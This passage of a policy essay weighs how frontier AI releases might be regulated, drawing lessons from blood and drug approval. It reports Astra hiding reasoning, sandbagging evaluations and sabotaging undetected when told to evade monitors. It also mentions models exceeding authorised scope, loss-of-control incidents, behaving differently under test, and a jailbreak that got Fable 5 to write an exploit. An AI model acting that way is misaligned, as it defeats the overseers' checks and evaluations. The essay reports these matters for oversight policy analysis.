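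The same overview gives reasons to trust these results less. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI replies that Astra was following instructions and that it breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. That is a fair point about how the model behaves today, but the permissive rule depends on tests revealing danger, so it becomes less reliable as models get better at concealment.

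On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So the permissive rule can stop a release if the developer sees the model misbehave.

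### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can also change its framework. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It now considers itself bound to delay only if, among other conditions, it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It also argued that evaluations had not produced the clear results expected under the old policy. Quick biology tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they did not show that it was dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were already available by the time one finished.

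The argument about competitors is a reason to drop a unilateral pledge, although every developer can make it about the others. The argument about evaluations is less persuasive. A fixed threshold is hard to apply when no test can establish whether a model has crossed it, but under the precautionary rule that Anthropic itself had applied to Opus 4, an unclear result is a reason for more caution.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a varied group of critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because it published the new policy.

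Anthropic has since delayed models anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. It would give staff at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

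That condition leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, and outsiders have no test result to check it against. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the company much with investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A fixed wait can begin without a validated test, but it protects people only if someone uses the time to learn about the model.

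### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release.

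Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The order also does little to supply most of the missing tests. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify for review on that ground. The order also does not specify which results would justify holding a model back or clearing it for release.

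In May, while officials were still considering the plan, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. For comparison, the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory.

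### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including access by the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

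The US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than the new executive order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first time the government is known to have used export control powers in this way.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

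The government seems to have applied something like the precautionary rule, though nobody can be sure without knowing its reasons. Anthropic's defence drew on the other two rules. Under the permissive rule, it pointed out that officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Under the comparative rule, it reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

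The comparison with weaker models is a strong answer to the Amazon report, because an attacker gained nothing from tricking Fable 5 into work that other models would do without a trick. The hours of testing are less reassuring. If testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, then by the rule of three, equally skilled attackers might still find one as often as every 1,000 hours. Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually.

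The company also argued that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model whenever someone finds one would stop almost all releases. If so, using a narrow jailbreak as the test for a dangerous model has a specificity of zero, because it flags all the harmless models too.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises, including earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Anthropic had also trained a classifier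 that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

The classifier blocked one route, which according to Anthropic's evidence had led to little of value. The commitments mostly concern later models, so neither measure settled how dangerous Fable 5 had been.

Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore had no standard for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Because the score depends partly on the comparison with existing tools, the same jailbreak will score lower as those tools become more dangerous.

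### The gated release of GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration, citing security, asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

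The restricted period lasted two weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) finds no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' probable calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Officials published no criteria for restricting a model, lifting a restriction or choosing the roughly 100 organisations that had access.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, argues that the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with a broad release. The essay predicts that the administration would refuse every request until it had a standard, but officials agreed to release both models within weeks. They did not publish a standard, so the next developer learned little about what it would have to show.

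The essay also argues that developers can learn what good safeguards look like only from real use, and that Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's safeguards quickly if the model had stayed available. This resembles Gans's argument that people discover harms by using a technology. This reasoning is convincing for false alarms, since users complain about them at once. It is much less convincing for a rare catastrophe, because millions of people could use a model for months before anyone tried to cause one.

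Delaying a release is also expensive. According to Hyperdimensional, developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. Companies can plan for this if they know the standard in advance. Otherwise, they may lose weeks of sales no matter what safeguards they build.

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework that the executive order called for. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework would cover. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. There is a case for keeping test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, with classified methods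 of assessment. If AI reviews did the same, a company could predict whether officials would review its model.

De Mooy also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and a deadline after which the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. American drug law had a similar deadline before 1962, and Frances Kelsey had to object repeatedly to keep thalidomide off the market. A review with such a deadline therefore protects the public only if the reviewers are able and willing to demand more evidence.

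### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU

European rules come closer to making a developer set its standard in advance. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can calculate that figure beforehand, but it measures the amount of computation used in training rather than the danger the model poses.

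State-of-the-art methods may still be unable to measure a risk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer has to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, mainly by dividing models into tiers according to what they can do. The developer should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for safeguards that might not work and for mistakes in the evaluations, such as failing to draw out a model's full ability. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to reduce it, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

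Suppose a developer decides not to accept a model that can complete more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and knows that better tools have typically raised earlier models' scores by 15 percentage points. If it applied the precautionary rule with a margin of that size, it would have to act when a model scored above 25%. But a margin in test points protects people only if someone knows how test points relate to harm, and nobody knows that for an unvalidated test. The code accepts estimates in words where numbers are not available, which is realistic but makes the margin harder to check.

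The code also includes a form of the comparative rule. A developer can do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, but the earlier model must generally have gone through the full process with acceptable results. This makes small increases in risk less likely to accumulate than if the developer could compare its model with any other on the market.

Developers choose their own acceptance criteria, so it matters a lot whether anyone challenges those criteria. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order restrictions and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The year's delays at OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies themselves or the US government, not the Commission.

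### State laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Such laws make it harder for a developer to abandon its framework unnoticed, but the developer still chooses the tests and the level of danger it will accept.

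Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to matter well beyond the state. The authorities there now want more than disclosure. On 18 November a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory safety standards, independent monitors inside AI companies and the power to order an emergency shutdown if catastrophe is imminent. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. The lack of tests would matter most for the shutdown power, because somebody would have to recognise that a catastrophe was imminent.

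California has also sued OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As in the blood cases, a court would judge harm after it occurred.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

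METR considered this kind of access necessary for telling a well-behaved model from one that has learned to avoid detection, so the access could help produce better tests. The companies still decide who receives it. In the same month as the accord, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new models.

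## How well do the blood and drug cases fit frontier AI?

Developers still decide when most frontier models are ready for release. In 2026 several people proposed giving a regulator that decision, or at least a veto over it, and some pointed to drug approval as the template.

### Proposals for an AI regulator

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, argued in October that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. He estimated that convincing the FDA takes about $1 billion of work, and called such a process "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In November he asked for an international authority to compare a model's expected benefits with its possible harms, according to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*.

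Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body more like the private one that regulates Wall Street, which the industry funds and the government oversees. TechCentral reports that under his plan AI companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, but that once the tests were "shown to be effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The White House has shown little enthusiasm for such ideas. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

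Hassabis would make a test mandatory only after confirming that it works. But for the gravest dangers, nobody has real cases to check a test against, so researchers might never be able to prove that it works, and the review would then stay voluntary. His plan needs a standard of proof that researchers can meet. They might have to show that different laboratories get the same results and that a model's scores predict how much it helps novices with laboratory work.

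*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, borrows from nuclear and biological safety instead of medicine. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. Government examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would check whether the safeguards match the hazard, which is easier than judging whether a product is safe. But someone would still have to assign each model to a level, and inspectors have no measure for models comparable to the amount of radioactive material in a building.

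The other proposals differ most in who bears the burden when the evidence is unclear:

- Senator Bernie Sanders would make companies suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.
- Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability, as Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports.
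- A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, much as drug companies could before 1962.
- Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only by going to a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable and close at hand, and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

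Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, as the benzene ruling did. Officials would struggle to meet that burden with unvalidated tests.

### What approval regulation needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The two reinforce each other, because companies test more thoroughly to win approval and the regulator can enforce its testing rules by refusing approval. Drug companies also expect to submit more products later, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

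In medicine this system relies on six conditions, which frontier AI meets only in part:

- Regulators can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can change what an AI model is able to do by retraining it or connecting it to new tools.
- They know which companies to regulate. The leading AI developers are well known, but many other firms modify and deploy their models.
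- Tests exist that can identify and measure the main risks.
- Regulators can see whether a company ran the tests. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug in people, whereas an AI developer can test in private and may keep no detailed record.
- Regulators can see that someone is developing a product. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, unless cheaper methods spread.
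- The industry is small enough to supervise, and doctors, insurers and courts help to enforce the rules. Similar institutions for AI are at an early stage.

Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk as the two main obstacles. They compare expert attacks on a model's safeguards to regulators' stress tests of financial companies, which cover only the scenarios someone has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

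They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The FDA began without the power to keep drugs off the market, because the 1906 law let the government act only after a product was on sale. The law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, while scientists were still working out how to run clinical trials. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from an American policy research group, goes further and argues that drug companies learned how their products worked largely because they needed evidence to enter the market. On this view, a lack of good tests is a reason to create an approval agency, because companies would then have a reason to develop them.

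That argument is persuasive where money and effort can produce the missing evidence. If approval depended on such evidence, developers would probably pay for laboratory trials with novices for every new model. But money cannot produce a set of past AI catastrophes to check a test against. A developer could therefore meet every requirement the agency knew how to set without settling whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

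The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit particular uses of AI better than the underlying models. Researchers can check a program that reads X-rays against patients' diagnoses, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model. The institute is right that particular uses are easier to measure, but a regulator who examined only those uses would miss someone asking the general-purpose model directly for help with a biological weapon.

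### A comparison by feature

| | Blood in the early 1980s | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Patients, mostly without warning | Patients, who can usually learn the known risks | Users, and strangers who never agreed |
| Does harm grow with the number of users? | Yes, and pooled plasma spread it further | Yes | Everyday harm does, but one user might cause a catastrophe |
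| Can anyone recall it? | Only stock not yet used | Only stock not yet used | Hosted models at once, published ones never |
| Can it behave differently under test? | No | No, though trial patients may differ from later ones | Yes, if it recognises the test |
| How fast it changes | The product stayed the same while infections multiplied | The molecule stays the same | New models every few months, and new tools alter old ones |
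| What delay costs | Shortages of something patients needed | Untreated illness | Usually the improvement over earlier models |
| Who holds the evidence | Blood banks, manufacturers and the CDC | The company, which must show the FDA its data | The developer, which largely chooses what to share |

An AI regulator is better placed than the FDA in two respects. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers faster than any company can recall a drug, and people who wait for a new model can usually keep using the old one. The most troublesome differences are that the harm may fall on people who don't use the model and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

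### Harm to people who never chose the product

AIDS campaigners based their case for early access on the fact that a patient who takes a risky drug hopes to gain from it and can first hear the danger explained by a doctor. That argument does not apply to an AI model that might help one user start an epidemic, because the people who fell ill would have had no say, and a warning or consent form for the user would not protect them. The regulator therefore has to decide how much risk strangers should bear and can't leave the choice to informed users.

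Medicine offers only partial precedents, such as vaccination against an infectious disease. The EU's ban on antibiotics in animal feed is closer, because farmers gained from the antibiotics while anyone might later have caught a resistant infection. But strangers can also benefit from AI, and a regulator has to count those benefits too. For example, when a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker fixes it, everyone who runs that software is safer.

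The number of users matters in an unusual way. Suppose that each user has a chance *q* of attempting a mass attack with a model's help. Among *N* users,

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If *q* is 1 in 10 million, the chance is about 1% with 100,000 users and 63% with 10 million. A limited release therefore reduces the danger, and choosing the first users carefully reduces it further.

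But a limited release is a poor way to measure the danger. If none of the first 100,000 users attempts an attack, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 33,000, which would mean about 3,000 attempts among 100 million users. This estimate also assumes that the first users resemble later ones, but a developer who admits only trusted organisations has deliberately chosen users who are less likely to attempt an attack.

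### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 worldwide overnight because the model ran on servers it controlled. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no authority can withdraw it after the developer publishes it. Amazon announced such a model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, according to Phillips.

Some medical treatments are irreversible too. Once Elevidys has delivered its gene, doctors cannot remove it, but stopping shipments still protected later patients. A developer cannot stop the supply of a published model, because users can copy it indefinitely, and some will retrain it to remove its safeguards. Theft has the same effect. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, while someone could steal an abandoned AI model and use it. Security therefore has to start during development.

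Publishing a model also rules out partial approval, because the model then becomes available to potentially everybody. Under Manski's rule, a regulator could limit the harm from a mistake by giving a new drug to only some patients.

A developer can offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. Until then it can still withdraw the model, but waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to learn how dangerous publication would be. Ordinary customers use the hosted model with its safeguards on, but some people would run it without them soon after publication, so the developer would also have to test a copy without safeguards.

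Holding back one model achieves less if somebody else publishes an equally capable one. Hassabis wants his tests to cover frontier models from every country, but as TechCentral observes, he has not explained how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. A national regulator can still delay the first publication of a model with a dangerous ability, though the delay is less useful if others catch up quickly.

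### The case against an approval agency

Critics of approval first object to the delay. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) claims that late drug approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals of drugs that companies later have to withdraw. It says a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients. AI models become outdated much faster. In Sky News Arabia's *An "FDA" for AI: is it a workable idea?*, the analyst Alan al-Qareh estimates that a new generation makes a model obsolete within six months. A slow review would then give the public outdated technology, while developers in countries without such rules moved ahead.

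A regulator without valid tests may also decide arbitrarily. When the FDA refuses a drug, it can tell the company which trial would change its decision. If an AI regulator cannot do the same, its refusals will depend on impressions or politics. After the Fable 5 suspension, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could use export controls against any company that "becomes inconvenient". In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's unpublished review framework a de facto licensing system. Semafor's *View* says few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as safe, because safety tests rely on lessons from past mistakes.

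Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman noted that very few companies could afford to train the most capable models, and suggested that this would make a regulator's work easier. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who favoured licensing, warned at the same hearing that big companies might capture the agency. Few start-ups could afford anything like Hinton's $1 billion of work. Unclear standards would make this worse, since companies with lawyers and contacts in government can more easily find out what officials want. The AI Now Institute, which sees much to learn from the FDA, concedes that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies.

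The comparison with drug delays is weaker than it looks from the figures. Carpenter and Ezell note that experiments, not the agency's decision, account for most of the cost of drug regulation, and the proposals for AI allow 30 to 60 days. Sixty days is still a third of a model's commercial life if that life is six months. But the public would usually lose two months of an improvement, whereas a patient with no other treatment loses a drug's entire benefit. Delay does much more harm when a model can do something valuable that no earlier model could.

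Exemptions could protect small companies. Hassabis would exempt start-ups. Anthropic's June framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the company has yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Such exemptions are safe only as long as dangerous abilities remain expensive to build. If a small company could build them cheaply, the regulator would have to choose between protecting competition and protecting the public.

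The charge of arbitrariness is the hardest to answer. Published criteria and written reasons would make decisions easier to challenge, but they cannot show how test scores relate to harm. However, a developer that releases a model after an unclear result is also guessing, and the public usually has less chance to question its reasons.

### Whether evidence has to come first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that governments should not wait for strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI. It warns that governments will neglect the risks that are hardest to study if the standard of evidence is too high. Opponents of regulation used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. The paper therefore recommends that the first AI rules produce evidence, for example through independent risk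 assessments and incident reports.

Britain's handling of hepatitis C fits their argument closely, because officials refused to screen blood without a study and refused to fund one. The argument supports duties to disclose and investigate, which cost little and are easy to repeal, much more strongly than it supports blocking a particular model. The fact that some regulators waited too long does not show that any given restriction would do good, and restrictions can outlast their purpose, as ALT testing of American blood did.

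The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. The critics object mainly to a veto, while Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell mainly want information. They conflict over a model that might cause a catastrophe before anyone has learned much from disclosure. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules first, but they acknowledge that the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape. For those harms, a government needs the power to stop a release on incomplete evidence. To limit abuse of that power, the law could specify which findings justify using it and make each order expire unless officials renew it and give their reasons.

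### Which practices carry over

Partial measures, which the Institute of Medicine recommended for blood, need the least adjustment for frontier AI. Protection against theft, filters on dangerous requests and limits on who can use the most dangerous functions all reduce risk without a validated test. Like blood screening, filters produce false alarms, in this case by blocking legitimate requests. Developers should measure and publish how often this happens.

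The Institute's triggers, which oblige officials to act when a stated event occurs, also suit AI, provided that someone other than the developer controls them. Anthropic, for example, wrote its own pledge to pause and was free to remove it. A trigger that depends on an unvalidated test should first lead to a reversible step, such as tighter access or further testing. A trigger will last longer if it refers to an observable event, such as a model breaking into a defended network without help, because models soon reach the top of any fixed scale.

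The need for independent analysis is at least as great as it was in 1983, when nobody checked the blood banks' estimate of one case per million. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Analysts need guaranteed access to the models. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan would require developers to provide it, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Analysts also need funding that the companies do not control. Drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, and the AI Now Institute warns that this gives the industry leverage over the agency. Hassabis's proposed body would be funded by the companies it tested, so a board with an independent majority might not be enough to keep it independent. Independent analysis also requires enough staff. American government agencies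 employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Collecting test data during use, as the West Nile programme did, carries over to frontier AI only under narrower conditions. The harm, or a reliable warning of it, must be common enough to appear among the first users, investigators must be able to recognise it, and the developer must be able to withdraw the model. On a hosted model, ways around the safeguards and minor disobedience by the model can meet these conditions. The conditions rule out biological attacks, because the first case could already be a disaster, and anything people do with a downloaded copy, because the developer will not see it.

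Someone also has to make sure that developers finish the studies. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale and significantly less afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study. AI developers would have even less reason to finish, because they would probably have replaced the model by then. To motivate them, a regulator could make permission expire if the results are late, and refuse to review the developer's next model until they arrive.
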